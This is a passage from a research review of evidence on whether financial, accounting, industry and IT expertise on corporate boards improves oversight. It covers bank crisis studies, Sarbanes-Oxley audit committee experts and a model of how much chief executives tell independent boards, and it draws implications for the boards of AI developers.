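| Gilani and colleagues | 572 listed US banks, 2001–2014 | Independent directors with financial expertise | Higher target capital |

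### Why the results conflict

Country alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the two US crisis studies contradict each other and so do the two German ones. The studies' different definitions of expertise explain more. Fernandes and Fich would credit a farmer who has sat on a bank's board for 20 years with 20 years of experience, and a finance professor who joined last year with about one. Minton and colleagues would count only the professor as an expert.

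The two US studies may therefore both be right, but about different kinds of directors. A long-serving director may remember the American bank failures of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and how this bank's managers behaved the last time property prices fell. A professor or a hedge fund manager may understand complex securities better but lack that experience. Minton and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the banks, the adjustments and the measure of expertise. Applying both measures to the same banks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

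In the German studies, Froneberg and colleagues count politicians as financial experts, following guidance from German banking supervisors, while Hau and Thum treat political appointees as a sign that a board lacks competence. Politicians held only about 3% of board seats at the cooperative banks, so how they were classified cannot have produced the result there.

Ownership also matters, because an expert who serves a listed bank's shareholders may favour risk that depositors and taxpayers partly bear. Members of a cooperative bank have much less to gain from such risk, since they are usually also its customers and cannot buy more votes by investing more. Loyalty to shareholders is therefore a poor explanation for the results at cooperative banks. Overconfidence, which Froneberg and colleagues propose, fits better, as does the possibility that riskier banks recruited business owners.

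The effect of adding a financial expert may depend most on how much the board already knows. Many board members at state-owned German banks had little experience in finance or management. The first competent member of such a board could ask what a mortgage-backed security was and why the bank held so many. At a bank whose directors already understand balance sheets, another expert adds less and may mostly make the board more confident.

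One result from the US draft complicates this account. When Minton and colleagues tested only whether a bank had at least one financial expert among its independent directors, the results were similar, so even the first expert did not seem to help. But a US board without financial experts differed from a Landesbank board, because its members could still be used to questioning managers. JPMorgan's ten non-experts included the current or former heads of Exxon Mobil, Johnson & Johnson and a cable television company, who would have scored well on the management part of Hau and Thum's index.

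More recent work also suggests that low competence is common and slow to change. Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) found that banks in 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 had highly independent boards with limited banking experience. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, found that board competence at German banks had improved only slightly despite new legislation, with public banks still behind. They also write that research in many countries has confirmed the link between competent boards and bank performance, which is too strong a claim given the results of Minton and colleagues and of Froneberg and colleagues. Hau and colleagues cite the collapse of Credit Suisse as a lesson about weak boards, but a single failure can only illustrate their argument, not test it.

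The finding most likely to carry over to AI developers is that the effect of adding expertise depends on how much the board already has. A board on which nobody understands how AI systems fail is more like the boards of the Landesbanken than JPMorgan's, so a first knowledgeable director could make a real difference. However, this evidence comes from a few dozen German banks whose boards lacked financial knowledge, which is much easier to find than knowledge of AI safety.

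### Whose interests the directors served

Other research suggests that banks with more shareholder-friendly governance fared worse in the crisis. Minton and colleagues cite a study of large banks in several countries by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, which found that those with shareholder-friendly boards did better before the crisis and worse during it. In *Shareholder Empowerment and Bank Bailouts*, Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues built an index of how hard a bank's rules and state law made it for shareholders to remove managers. US banks with fully protected managers were 19 to 26 percentage points less likely to need a bailout than those whose managers had no protection.

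Both findings bear on how to read the US results, though neither is about expertise. If shareholders wanted more risk in 2005, a board that listened to them would have allowed it, and directors who understood finance would have known how to take it. In the sample that Minton and colleagues used, banks with more independent boards had less volatile shares, which does not suggest that independent directors were simply pushing for risk. But these banks were also more likely to receive TARP money. The researchers find the TARP result hard to interpret because banks could take the money as cheap funding as well as out of need.

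Expert directors can also serve people other than shareholders. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2008), by Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, examines bankers who joined the boards of non-financial companies. When commercial bankers joined, companies raised more outside finance, but mostly companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Lending to such companies is safe for banks but less useful to shareholders. Having investment bankers on the board was associated with larger bond issues and worse acquisitions. Some of the bankers' influence seems to have benefited the financial industry. An AI developer that recruits a director from a major supplier, customer or investor could face the same problem.

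### Were the risks badly judged?

Losing more in a crisis does not prove that a bank judged its risks badly. Suppose a strategy adds 4 points to a bank's annual return in normal years and loses 40 points in a crisis. If crises come once in 20 years, the strategy adds an average of 1.8 points a year, and shareholders who can bear the bad year should want it. If crises come once in eight years, it loses an average of 1.5 points a year. A study that covers one crisis can measure the 40-point loss but provides little evidence of how often crises occur. An AI developer's board has even less evidence, because no long record of AI disasters exists.

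Minton and colleagues say in the 2014 article that experts' support for risk was consistent with maximising shareholder value at the time. Their 2011 summary gives some reason to doubt this, since banks with more experts had significantly worse returns over 2003 to 2008 as a whole. But risk-taking will look unwise over any period that ends at the bottom of a crash, just as it would have looked wiser than it was from 1995 to 2006.

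Repeated losses are better evidence of poor judgement. Hau and Thum describe several at WestLB, a Landesbank owned by public bodies in North Rhine-Westphalia. It lost heavily on currency trading soon after its foundation in 1973 and on unsecured investments in the Russian crisis of 1998, then lost almost €4 billion in 2003. In the 2007–2009 crisis, its owners had to guarantee €5 billion. Public owners injected almost €9 billion into the Landesbanken between 1991 and 2005. Such a record is hard to attribute to a single unlucky bet. It is for the inquiries that follow a bank's failure to establish whether the directors were told about the risks and understood them.

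### Capital after the crisis

Evidence on bank capital shows that financial experts do not always favour thinner safety margins. Gilani and colleagues estimated each bank's target capital ratio and how quickly the bank made up any shortfall. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors had higher targets and spent less time below them. When below target, these banks were more likely to raise money by selling new shares, which existing shareholders often dislike.

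Gilani and colleagues did more than Minton and colleagues to address selection. They used the local supply of potential directors as an instrument, and they also used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which led banks to recruit financial experts for their risk committees. Their conclusion held in both tests, though the Act changed much else in banking.

The effect was stronger when the experts currently worked in financial companies or sat on several financial boards, so a bank's failure would have done more damage to their careers. It was also stronger where supervisors were stricter, which the researchers measured partly by comparing regions overseen by different Federal Reserve Banks.

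These results seem to contradict the finding that larger US banks with more experts had less capital in 2006. Gilani and colleagues point out that their sample was larger and covered more than the crisis years. The later years may matter a lot, because supervisors pressed banks to hold more capital after the crisis. One explanation that fits both studies is that experts are good at getting what the people they answer to want, which was higher returns in 2006 and more capital in 2012. If that is right, an expert on an AI developer's board will do more for safety when someone outside the company is asking for it. AI developers do not face routine supervision like that of banks, so the findings about capital may carry over less well.

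### Does risk-management experience work differently?

A director who has run a risk department might behave differently from one who has made deals, but the studies above do not compare them. Minton and colleagues put all their experts in one group, and Hau and Thum gave points for finance experience without singling out risk management.

Researchers have instead studied structures, such as whether a bank has a chief risk officer or a risk committee. In the October 2010 draft, banks with a chief risk officer had returns about 10 points higher in the crisis, but the estimate was statistically significant in only two of six versions of the test, and only at the 10% level. Having a separate risk committee made no significant difference. Having financial experts on the board was almost completely uncorrelated with having a risk committee. Minton and colleagues cite work by Andrew Ellul and Vijay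 Yerramilli, who scored the risk management of the largest US bank holding companies and found that those with the highest scores at the start of the crisis fared better.

Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk governance*, studied US bank holding companies after regulators raised their expectations of boards. Banks that adopted risk appetite practices, by which a board sets and checks its limits on risk, performed significantly better. The practices were also strongly linked to tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. Well-run banks may have adopted the practices sooner, so the study does not establish that the practices caused the better performance.

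These results slightly favour risk management over financial expertise, but they concern banks' practices rather than their directors' knowledge. A board can set limits on risk even if none of its members has worked in risk management, and having a former risk officer as a director doesn't ensure that it will.

Froneberg and colleagues cite evidence on German banks from 1994 to 2010 that risk fell when executive teams gained members with doctorates. The evidence comes from changes that followed mandatory retirements, so their timing did not depend on how the bank was doing. But these executives ran the banks rather than overseeing them as directors, and a doctorate may be in any subject. The finding suggests that managers' education affects how much risk a bank takes, but it leaves open whether a director with the same education could restrain managers who lacked it.

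## Did requiring a financial expert on audit committees improve oversight?

The banks in these studies chose their own experts, whereas Congress pressed almost every listed US company to put a financial expert on its audit committee. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, codified as *Disclosure of audit committee financial expert*, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies disclose whether the committee has at least one such expert and, if not, explain why. A company without an expert can therefore comply by saying so and giving a reason in its annual report.

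In 1999 a committee set up by the SEC and the stock exchanges had already recommended that every audit committee have at least one member with accounting or related financial expertise. According to *Audit Committee Expertise* (Szerwo, 2017), the exchanges adopted the committee's advice that members should be independent and able to read accounts, but not its recommendation to include an expert.

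### How the SEC defined an expert

Congress left the definition of "financial expert" to the SEC but asked it to consider people's experience as accountants, auditors or financial officers. The SEC (2002) first proposed a definition close to that. The definition drew more comments than any other part of the proposal, and most commenters thought it was too strict. In its final rule, the SEC (2003) kept five required attributes but loosened three of them.

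| What the expert must know | Proposed, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understands them | Understands them |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Has applied accounting principles to items like the company's own | Can assess how the principles apply to such items in general |
| Work on financial statements | Has prepared or audited statements that raise similar issues | Has prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated statements of similar complexity, or actively supervised people who did |
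| Internal controls over financial reporting | Has experience with them | Understands them |
| The audit committee's functions | Understands them | Understands them |

Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands, and reserves are amounts it sets aside for expected losses. Both depend on managers' judgement, so managers can easily use them to make results look better.

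The SEC widened the third attribute most. It accepted that small companies might struggle to recruit someone who had prepared or audited accounts. It also reasoned that investment bankers, venture investors and financial analysts study accounts closely and sceptically, so they would be well prepared to question managers and auditors. It changed the second attribute because insurers and oil companies use unusual estimates. The few people with experience of them often worked for competitors, and the SEC did not want to make companies either recruit from a rival or admit that they had no expert.

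Someone who has supervised financial or accounting staff qualifies only if they took part in resolving accounting questions themselves. The SEC warned that a chief executive who ran operations and left the accounts to others probably would not qualify. People can also acquire the five required attributes by overseeing companies' reporting, as some bank regulators do, or through "other relevant experience", though education alone is not enough. One person must have all five, because Congress wrote of "at least one member". The company's own board decides who qualifies.

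The resulting category was broad. The trade magazine CFO wrote that nearly anyone who had ever touched a financial statement could in theory qualify, and quoted the research director of the National Association of Corporate Directors calling the standard "somewhat loose". Twenty years later, the law firm Perkins Coie still told companies in *Audit Committee Financial Expert Casts a Wide Net* (2023) that venture investors and stock analysts may qualify.

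### How companies complied

Many companies already had a financial expert on their audit committee. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, searched directors' career histories for experience that matched the SEC's broad definition. In 2001, before the Act, the average audit committee had 1.9 such members, or 48.7% of its seats. By 2008 it had 2.2, or 59.5%. Committees stayed about the same size, so companies seem to have replaced other members with experts.

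The change was larger among accountants, although the final rule did not require them. Szerwo counted members who had worked as auditors, financial officers or controllers, or who were certified public accountants. They held 19.5% of audit committee seats in 2002 and 36.7% in 2014. The share of committees with a former partner of an audit firm rose from 12.9% to 28.0%.

The law firm Cooley's *Audit Committee Disclosure* notes that nearly every company now has at least one designated expert. Companies often name only one even when several members qualify. *Audit Committee Financial Experts*, a 2025 review of the research, attributes this to fear of lawsuits, although the SEC's rule states that the designation does not increase a director's legal liability. Counting official designations therefore understates how many experts a committee has.

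### What investors expected of experts

If investors think a new director will improve a company's accounts, its share price should rise when they hear of the appointment. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, measured share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees, adjusting for expected price movements. Prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts but did not react to appointments of other financial experts. The gains were concentrated at already well-governed companies. An earlier and smaller study, *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, found a positive reaction to financial expertise in 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001.

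DeFond and colleagues' result suggests that the SEC's first definition was closer to what investors valued. But companies chose to make these appointments before the rule took effect. Investors may also have been reacting to what the appointment revealed about the company, since a company with something to hide has little reason to appoint an accountant.

Experts do seem to understand their companies' figures better than colleagues who attend the same meetings. The 2025 review cites research showing that audit committee members with financial expertise make larger profits than other members when they buy their own company's shares. This is evidence of knowledge, but the experts used it for personal gain, which may not be what shareholders intended.

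### Did financial reporting improve?

Researchers have mostly looked for three signs of poor reporting. The first is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The second is a material weakness, a flaw in internal controls serious enough to let a large error through. The third is unusual accruals, those that a company's sales and assets do not explain or that never turn into cash.

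Early studies linked financial expertise on audit committees to better financial reporting. Badolato and colleagues cite three from before the Act that found less fraud or fewer restatements where committees had such expertise, the largest covering 159 companies that restated their earnings. They also cite a 2005 study by Jayanthi Krishnan that linked expertise to fewer weaknesses in internal controls. Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010), in *The Association Between Accruals Quality and the Characteristics of Accounting Experts*, linked expertise to higher-quality accruals in 770 observations from after the Act. Krishnan and Visvanathan (2008), in *The association between audit committee directors' accounting expertise and accounting conservatism*, found that S&P 500 companies with accounting experts on their audit committees had more cautious accounts, which recognise bad news sooner than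 good.

Most of these studies compare companies with and without experts, so they share the selection problem. As Szerwo points out, they also rely largely on experts appointed before the Act.

Szerwo's dissertation is the most direct test from the period after the rule was established, covering 24,163 annual observations of US companies from 2006 to 2014. Committees with more accounting experts had better accruals and fewer material weaknesses. So did committees with more financial experts of other kinds, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Neither kind of expert was clearly linked to restatements. Even former audit partners did no better as a group.

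Szerwo then separated the experts by when they had first joined the audit committee of any listed company. Former audit partners who first joined one before the Act were the only group linked to better results on all three measures, including at companies that appointed them after it. He concludes that the rush to recruit after 2002 diluted the benefit. But these partners may simply have been more practised, since by 2006 they had several years of committee experience. They may also have been the best of their generation, because companies would have stopped appointing the weaker ones. Either explanation would be consistent with the US bank study in which directors' years of experience were associated with smaller losses.

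The lack of an observed link between experts and restatements is weak evidence that experts are useless. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator, reports in *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) that serious restatements occurred at a rate of about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024. If experts cut that rate by a fifth, a researcher would need roughly 11,000 annual observations of companies with experts and as many of companies without to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Nearly every company now has an expert, so researchers have to compare committees with more experts against committees with fewer.

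European evidence is more favorable to accountants. *Audit Committee Competence and Earnings Management in Europe* covers non-financial companies in five countries from 2006 to 2013. Of the four types of expertise it separates, only experience as an auditor was associated with less earnings manipulation, and the association was strongest on smaller and less active committees. Szerwo likewise found that the early audit partners in his study made more difference outside the S&P 500 and outside regulated industries. Both results suggest that an expert adds most where few other people are checking, and most AI developers' boards are in that position on safety.

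Knowledge of the industry also seems to help. Jeffrey Cohen, Udi Hoitash and colleagues (2014), cited in the 2025 review, found that audit committee members with both accounting and industry expertise outperformed those with accounting expertise alone. An accountant can check that an insurer has followed the rules for estimating future claims, but someone who has worked in insurance is more likely to recognize when the estimate is too low. The SEC had decided not to require experts to have industry knowledge, because so few people had it.

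### Experts whom managers can ignore

Badolato and colleagues asked whether an expert also needs enough standing to confront a chief executive. They measured status by the number of other public company boards a person sat on, the number of other private company boards, and degrees from elite universities. An audit committee had high relative status if its lead over the chief executive and chief financial officer was above the median on all three measures. The study covers 29,074 annual observations from 2001 to 2008. Its main outcome is irregularities, defined as misreporting that led to a settled shareholder lawsuit or to enforcement action for intentional misconduct.

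Financial expertise alone was not associated with irregularities, though it was associated with smaller unusual accruals. Expertise combined with high status was associated with fewer irregularities. The estimated difference in the annual rate of irregularities between high-status committees and others was 0.5 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 2.8%. In a smaller sample with more data on governance, the difference was 1.3 points.

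The 0.5 figure applies only to a committee made up entirely of financial experts. It is the sum of two estimates. High status alone was associated with 2.1 points more irregularities, and the combination of status and expertise with 2.6 points fewer, but the second estimate shrinks as the share of experts falls. At the 2008 average of about 60% experts, the estimates imply slightly more irregularities where status was high. They imply fewer only once experts fill roughly four-fifths of the seats, though this arithmetic is approximate because the underlying model is not linear. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of adding one prominent expert to an ordinary committee.

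Other results support the idea that status matters when directors and managers are in conflict. The combination of status and expertise was not linked to honest accounting errors, which nobody is trying to defend. The findings could also be explained by high-status directors avoiding dubious companies, but the researchers found that a committee's relative status did not change differently in the years before misconduct began.

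Accountants tended to lower a committee's status, because retired auditors usually hold fewer board seats than former chief executives. Among the types of expertise, only experience supervising financial reporting, typically as a chief executive, was associated with fewer irregularities, and only on high-status committees. This gives the SEC's wider definition some support, which the share-price study does not. Accountants may be better at noticing a doubtful estimate, while former chief executives may be better at refusing to accept it.

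In their 2013 draft, Badolato and colleagues warned that pressure to recruit experts may have made some audit committees less able to deter manipulation. The abstract of their 2014 article omits that warning and refers to the "benefits and limitations" of expertise, a milder wording that fits the evidence better. Still, a safety researcher taking a first directorship at an AI developer would score low on two of the three measures of status and might face a famous chief executive.

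### What a disclosure rule can do

The SEC estimated that its new disclosures, which also covered codes of ethics, would take each company about an hour a year. But companies feared that investors would punish them for admitting they had no expert, so the rule acted much like a requirement to appoint one. Once nearly every company could name an expert, investors could learn little from the label about which committees were strong. The label had become something of a formality, even though the people on the committees had changed.

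Requiring an expert works well in accounting because the profession has already agreed what an expert should know. The first attribute in the SEC's definition of a financial expert is an understanding of generally accepted accounting principles, a written body of rules that managers, auditors and directors all use. A director can ask whether an estimate follows these rules, and an outside auditor has to give an opinion on the same question. If they all miss an error, a restatement may reveal it, and researchers can count restatements.

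Many other risks have no such standard. The SEC later proposed a similar disclosure requirement for directors' cybersecurity expertise, then dropped it. A rule for AI safety would have to specify which principles the expert must understand, but developers and researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe. Boards would again choose their own experts, and without an equivalent of the financial restatement to expose failures, a poor choice might go unnoticed until something went badly wrong.

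## Do independent directors know enough about the company to challenge its managers?

A retired auditor can check a company's accounts against rules that every company follows, but an outsider can't use a rulebook to find out which projects are running late, or which engineers have stopped raising objections because nobody listened. Directors mostly learn such things from managers.

Boards face a trade-off between knowledge and independence. Executives who sit on the board know the company but depend on the chief executive for their careers. Outsiders are freer to object but often know too little about the company to spot problems. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) adds that managers decide how much outsiders learn, and may tell a board less because it is independent.

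### Why a chief executive might tell the board less

Adams and Ferreira built a mathematical model of a board that both advises the chief executive and can overrule him. The chief executive likes advice because it improves results and leaves him in control, but he dislikes being overruled, partly because he values power for its own sake and partly because his subordinates may respect him less afterwards. The board does both jobs better when it knows more about the company, and it depends on him for much of that knowledge.

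In the model, shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board, choosing how independent it will be. A more independent board finds it easier to oppose him. An unusual decision then comes up, such as which new business to enter, and the chief executive learns which group of projects is worth considering. Sometimes the board learns this too. Otherwise, only he knows, and he has to decide whether to tell the board.

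The directors then investigate. They have time to study only one group of projects, so if they don't know which group matters, they learn nothing useful. Finally, the board either takes control and picks the project, or leaves the choice to the chief executive and advises him. His favourite project differs somewhat from the one best for shareholders. If the board told him exactly which project was best, he would use that information to pursue his own preference, so it gives him only a rough idea. Even so, an informed board gives better advice than an uninformed one.

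An informed board also overrules him more often, since it can be more confident of choosing well. He therefore shares what he knows only if

(M − E) + p × (E − b) ≥ 0

M is the manager's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and E is the uncertainty that remains after it, so the first bracket is what he gains from advice. p is the extra chance of being overruled once the board is informed, which rises in proportion to the board's independence, and b is the value he puts on control. If the board overrules him, he loses b, but the board chooses well, which is worth E to him. When b is larger than E, there is a level of independence beyond which the loss outweighs the gain from advice. He tells the board everything below that level and nothing above it.

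The best board for shareholders depends on how much the chief executive values control. If he cares little about it, they can elect a fully independent board and he will still confide in it. If he cares more, they may do best with a friendlier board, as independent as it can be while he still confides in it. If he cares a great deal, he would confide only in a very compliant board, and shareholders may prefer a fully independent one that he tells nothing. That choice makes sense only if directors have a reasonable chance of learning the facts some other way.

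Adams and Ferreira argue that part-time directors may not know what information they need, so they can't write a contract that punishes the chief executive for withholding it. An outside expert could help even if she knew nothing about the company, because she would know what records a well-run company keeps and could notice that one was missing.

In a two-board system like Germany's, a chief executive has less to fear from asking for advice, because his advisers can't use what he says to overrule him. Adams and Ferreira conclude that rules requiring boards to be more independent may hurt shareholders in companies with a single board, but not in companies with two.

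The model measures success by shareholder value. A board concerned about harm to outsiders might accept lower profits in return for more control, but it would need the same information. Founders who still run their companies, as at several AI developers, may value control especially highly. In that case, the model predicts either a friendly board or a chief executive who does not share information with the board.

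### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented figures and is simpler than the model. A decision is worth 4 to the company if the chief executive keeps what he knows to himself, 6 if he shares it, and 10 if the board then corrects his choice. He shares what he knows only if the board corrects at most half of his decisions.

A board that corrects exactly half of them gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. If it corrects more than half, the manager stops talking. The board then has nothing to base its corrections on, and every decision is worth 4.

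Now suppose that an expert joins the board who can reach a decision worth 7 without his help.

| Share of decisions the board corrects | Does the chief executive share? | Average value without the expert | Average value with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| A quarter | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Half | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Three-quarters | No | 4 | 6.25 |
| All | No | 4 | 7 |

A strict board with an expert produces 7, which is still less than the 8 that a friendly board produces by correcting half the decisions. But with the expert, too much independence loses the company 1 instead of 4. The expert matters more if the chief executive is less willing to accept correction. If he shared information only when the board corrected at most a tenth of his decisions, a friendly board would produce 6.4, less than the strict board with an expert. The two boards would be equal if his limit were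 a quarter.

The table assumes that adding an expert director doesn't change how much the manager is willing to share. He might share more, since silence no longer protects his control if she can overrule him anyway. He might also share less, because she can make better use of what he says. *Expertise, Structure, and Reputation of Corporate Boards*, another theoretical paper, concludes that directors' expertise can harm shareholders even when the board is trying to serve them. Rather than a friendly board, it recommends directors who are biased against the manager, especially when those directors are highly expert.

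### What happened when companies had to add outsiders

Researchers can't easily observe how much managers tell their boards, but they can check whether independent directors do better at companies that are easier to understand. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US listed companies needed a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit committees. Some already had them. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) used this difference as an instrument to study board changes that the rules forced on companies. In 2000, 36% of the companies in the sample did not meet the new requirements. The share with a majority of independent directors rose from about 76% that year to 94% in 2005.

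The study treated a company as harder for outsiders to understand if few stock analysts followed it, if their earnings forecasts were far from the actual results, or if the analysts disagreed with one another.

Adding outside directors made no difference to performance on average. Where information about the company was easy to get, having one standard deviation more outsiders on the board was associated with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher and a Tobin's Q (the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets) 11% higher. Where information was hard to get, the same increase was associated with a return on assets 2.2 points lower and a Tobin's Q 17.8% lower. These figures come from a draft, but the article Duchin and colleagues published in 2010 reports the same pattern.

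The design deals with the selection problem better than most research on boards. However, companies that few analysts followed may have found the Act's other new rules harder to bear, and a fall of almost 18% in value seems a lot to attribute to a few new directors. Directors also see board papers that analysts never see, so they may understand a company that outside investors do not.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the average effect. Tosun, in *Changes in Corporate Governance*, compared forced and voluntary changes at US companies from 1998 to 2009 and found that return on assets and sales growth fell at companies that had to add independent directors. Wintoki (2008) found no causal link between board structure and performance at more than 6,000 companies after adjusting for their earlier performance. Duchin and colleagues suggest that studies often find no effect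 because the good and bad effects cancel out.

An AI developer is probably hard for outsiders to understand. Stock analysts don't publish earnings forecasts for it if it is privately held, and the facts that matter most for safety are technical and internal. That makes it a poor candidate for a board of outsiders who know little about AI. But all these studies measure profits and market value, so they don't show whether the same outsiders would prevent a disaster.

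### Complex companies and research-heavy ones

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, argue that the right board depends on what the company needs from it. Complex companies need more advice, and they have larger boards with more outside directors. Tobin's Q rises with board size at these companies and falls with it at simple ones, and the number of outside directors drives both results. Companies that spend heavily on research and development, however, have a higher proportion of insiders on their boards, and Coles and colleagues found some evidence that Tobin's Q at these companies rises with that proportion. They attribute this to the importance of insiders' knowledge of the company.

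An AI developer is both complex and research-heavy, so the two findings lead to opposite recommendations. It may need outsiders who understand regulation or finance as well as insiders who know how its systems behave. An executive who runs safety testing would bring that inside knowledge to the board, but she would also vote on the plans of the person who can dismiss her.

The selection problem, which Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out in board research generally, applies to both patterns. Complexity is also hard to measure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025) objects that earlier research used crude stand-ins, such as a company's size or its number of business segments, which may also reflect other characteristics.

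### The cost of watching closely

A board can also spend so much effort on checking managers that it gives them poor advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, call a board an intense monitor if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of the three main oversight committees (audit, executive pay and nominations). These boards were better at oversight. They were more likely to replace a chief executive when results were bad, they paid less excess compensation, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But they gave weaker strategic advice, and their managers were more short-sighted. Faleye and colleagues conclude from companies' market values that the harm outweighed the benefit, especially where operations were complex or where innovation or acquisitions mattered most.

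This fits Adams and Ferreira's prediction that managers confide less in boards that watch them closely. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that directors ran out of time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight* reports that the reforms greatly increased committee members' workload, and that the share of independent directors on more than one committee rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011. A company can add directors if the problem is time, but that won't help if the problem is trust.

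Committees can cut directors off from information. Adams and Ferreira suggested that an audit committee could do some of the work of a separate supervisory board. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2016) later found in *Death by Committee?* that boards had delegated more and more work to committees made up entirely of independent directors, and that this may have created barriers between those directors and the executives on the board. Average Tobin's Q fell by 4.1% after the reforms, though much else changed in those years.

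For an AI developer, the losses in market value may matter less than the improvements in oversight. A board whose main concern is catastrophic risk might accept worse strategic advice in return for stricter oversight. However, Faleye and colleagues found improvements in pay, dismissals and accounts, and a board can do well on all of these without understanding a technical danger. A safety committee of outsiders would also need to hear regularly from the people who test the models.

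### Directors who know the industry

Independent directors who have worked in the same industry may avoid the trade-off, since they know the business without owing their careers to this chief executive. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found that companies manipulated earnings significantly less when their audit committees included such directors. Chief executives received less excess pay when more of these directors sat on the pay committee, and were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance when more of these directors sat on the full board. Knowing the industry therefore did not make directors too sympathetic to managers in these oversight tasks. CEIBS's *Experience Matters for Effectiveness of Independent Board Directors*, a summary of the study, adds that returns were better on acquisitions outside the company's own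 line of business.

*Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?* found that banks whose independent directors had worked in finance were more likely to force out their chief executives, and that this expertise reduced risk-taking after a forced departure. The result does not contradict the crisis studies that linked financial experts to larger losses, since the experts' influence may depend on whether the board has already decided that something is wrong.

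An industry can be a very broad category. Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues (2012), in *Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?*, count an independent director as an expert if he or she has worked in an industry with the same two-digit code as the company's. The code for business services includes both software developers and advertising agencies, so a former advertising executive would count as an industry expert on the board of a software company.

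Directors with closer and more current knowledge of a company's business are harder to recruit. US antitrust law bars companies from taking directors from their competitors (Dass, Kini and colleagues, 2014, *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*), and other conflicts also shrink the pool of AI experts. Companies can instead recruit from their suppliers' or customers' industries. Dass and colleagues found that companies did this more often when they were poorly informed about those industries, and that these directors had a larger effect on performance when information problems were worse. The directors also helped companies cope with shocks to their industry and shortened the time between paying for supplies and collecting money from customers.

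*Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* found that managers' forecasts were more accurate when more directors came from related industries, particularly under high uncertainty. This held even where these directors were unlikely to be monitoring managers, which suggests that they were passing on information. Because they know things that managers don't, managers have a reason to confide in them. A chip supplier's executive on an AI developer's board could explain what computing power will cost next year, but she would have no special insight into whether the developer's latest model was safe.

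Companies chose these directors too. Kang writes in *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors* that little is known about when companies can use experts as advisers without weakening oversight.

### When outside expertise can replace inside knowledge

Outside expertise works best when the company's problem resembles problems that other companies have had. An accountant can recognise an inflated estimate because she has seen honest ones, and a former industry executive can tell whether poor results reflect bad management or a bad year for the whole industry. Because they are comparing the company with others, they need relatively little information from inside it, and much of it is in audited documents.

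A director's expertise is not much help when the answer is a fact about the company that only its employees know. A machine-learning researcher on an AI developer's board would know that a model can do well on a safety test because similar questions appeared in its training data. She could ask whether anyone had checked for this, and judge whether the check was good enough. But she couldn't tell from her own knowledge whether this model's training data contained such questions, so she would not learn the answer if the staff had not looked, or if managers falsely told her they had.

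A director with relevant expertise but no inside knowledge could still notice if a report left out a problem, and ask for the missing information. Expertise therefore partly substitutes for inside knowledge, and it is most useful when the board can also get documents and speak to staff without going through the chief executive.

### How long should directors stay?

Directors can also gain inside knowledge by staying on the board for years. After ten years of six meetings a year, a director has attended 60 and can compare what managers promised with what happened. But she has probably also approved most of the strategy she is supposed to question, and may have become a friend of the chief executive. The NYSE's fixed tests of independence cover employment and payments, so she would still pass them.

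In Adams and Ferreira's terms, a director who serves for a long time becomes more likely to know the facts without being told, but also finds it harder to oppose the chief executive. Her reluctance has a benefit, because it makes him more willing to talk to her. In the invented example, decisions are worth 4 when the director is a newcomer whom he doesn't trust. After some years she may hear everything and correct half of his decisions, which raises the value to 8. If she eventually corrects only a tenth, the value falls to 6.4, although she knows more than ever.

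The evidence doesn't show where that decline begins. The bank and audit-committee studies that found benefits from long experience also counted experience gained at other companies, so they don't isolate the effect of long service on one board. A board can reduce the risk by staggering appointments, so that some members remember the last crisis and others have no past decisions to defend.

Long service is likely to be less valuable at an AI developer. Most of these companies are young, and they replace their systems so often that what a director learned about a model three years ago may be of little use today. Directors may also lose their independence sooner, because some will have known the founders for years before joining the board.

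## Do directors with technology or engineering backgrounds prevent technical failures?

Most research on technical directors concerns computer systems, which fail often enough for researchers to count the failures. But the counts can mislead. A company can suffer a data breach without noticing, so a director who helps it detect more breaches can make its record look worse. Companies also tend to recruit technical directors after a failure, which makes these directors appear to cause failures.

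### IT experts on audit committees

The most favourable evidence comes from accounting. Ashraf, Michas and Russomanno (2020), in *The Impact of Audit Committee Information Technology Expertise*, found that companies with an IT expert on the audit committee were less likely to materially restate their accounts. They also announced their earnings sooner and were less likely to report a material weakness related to IT, a category that accounts for 55% of all reported material weaknesses.

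A company with good computer systems might attract an IT expert and also keep accurate accounts. Ashraf and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on only companies that already had high-quality IT, and the results held. They also compared companies with themselves over time and looked for an effect where there should have been none. They say these last checks "largely" support their conclusion, which suggests that not every one did.

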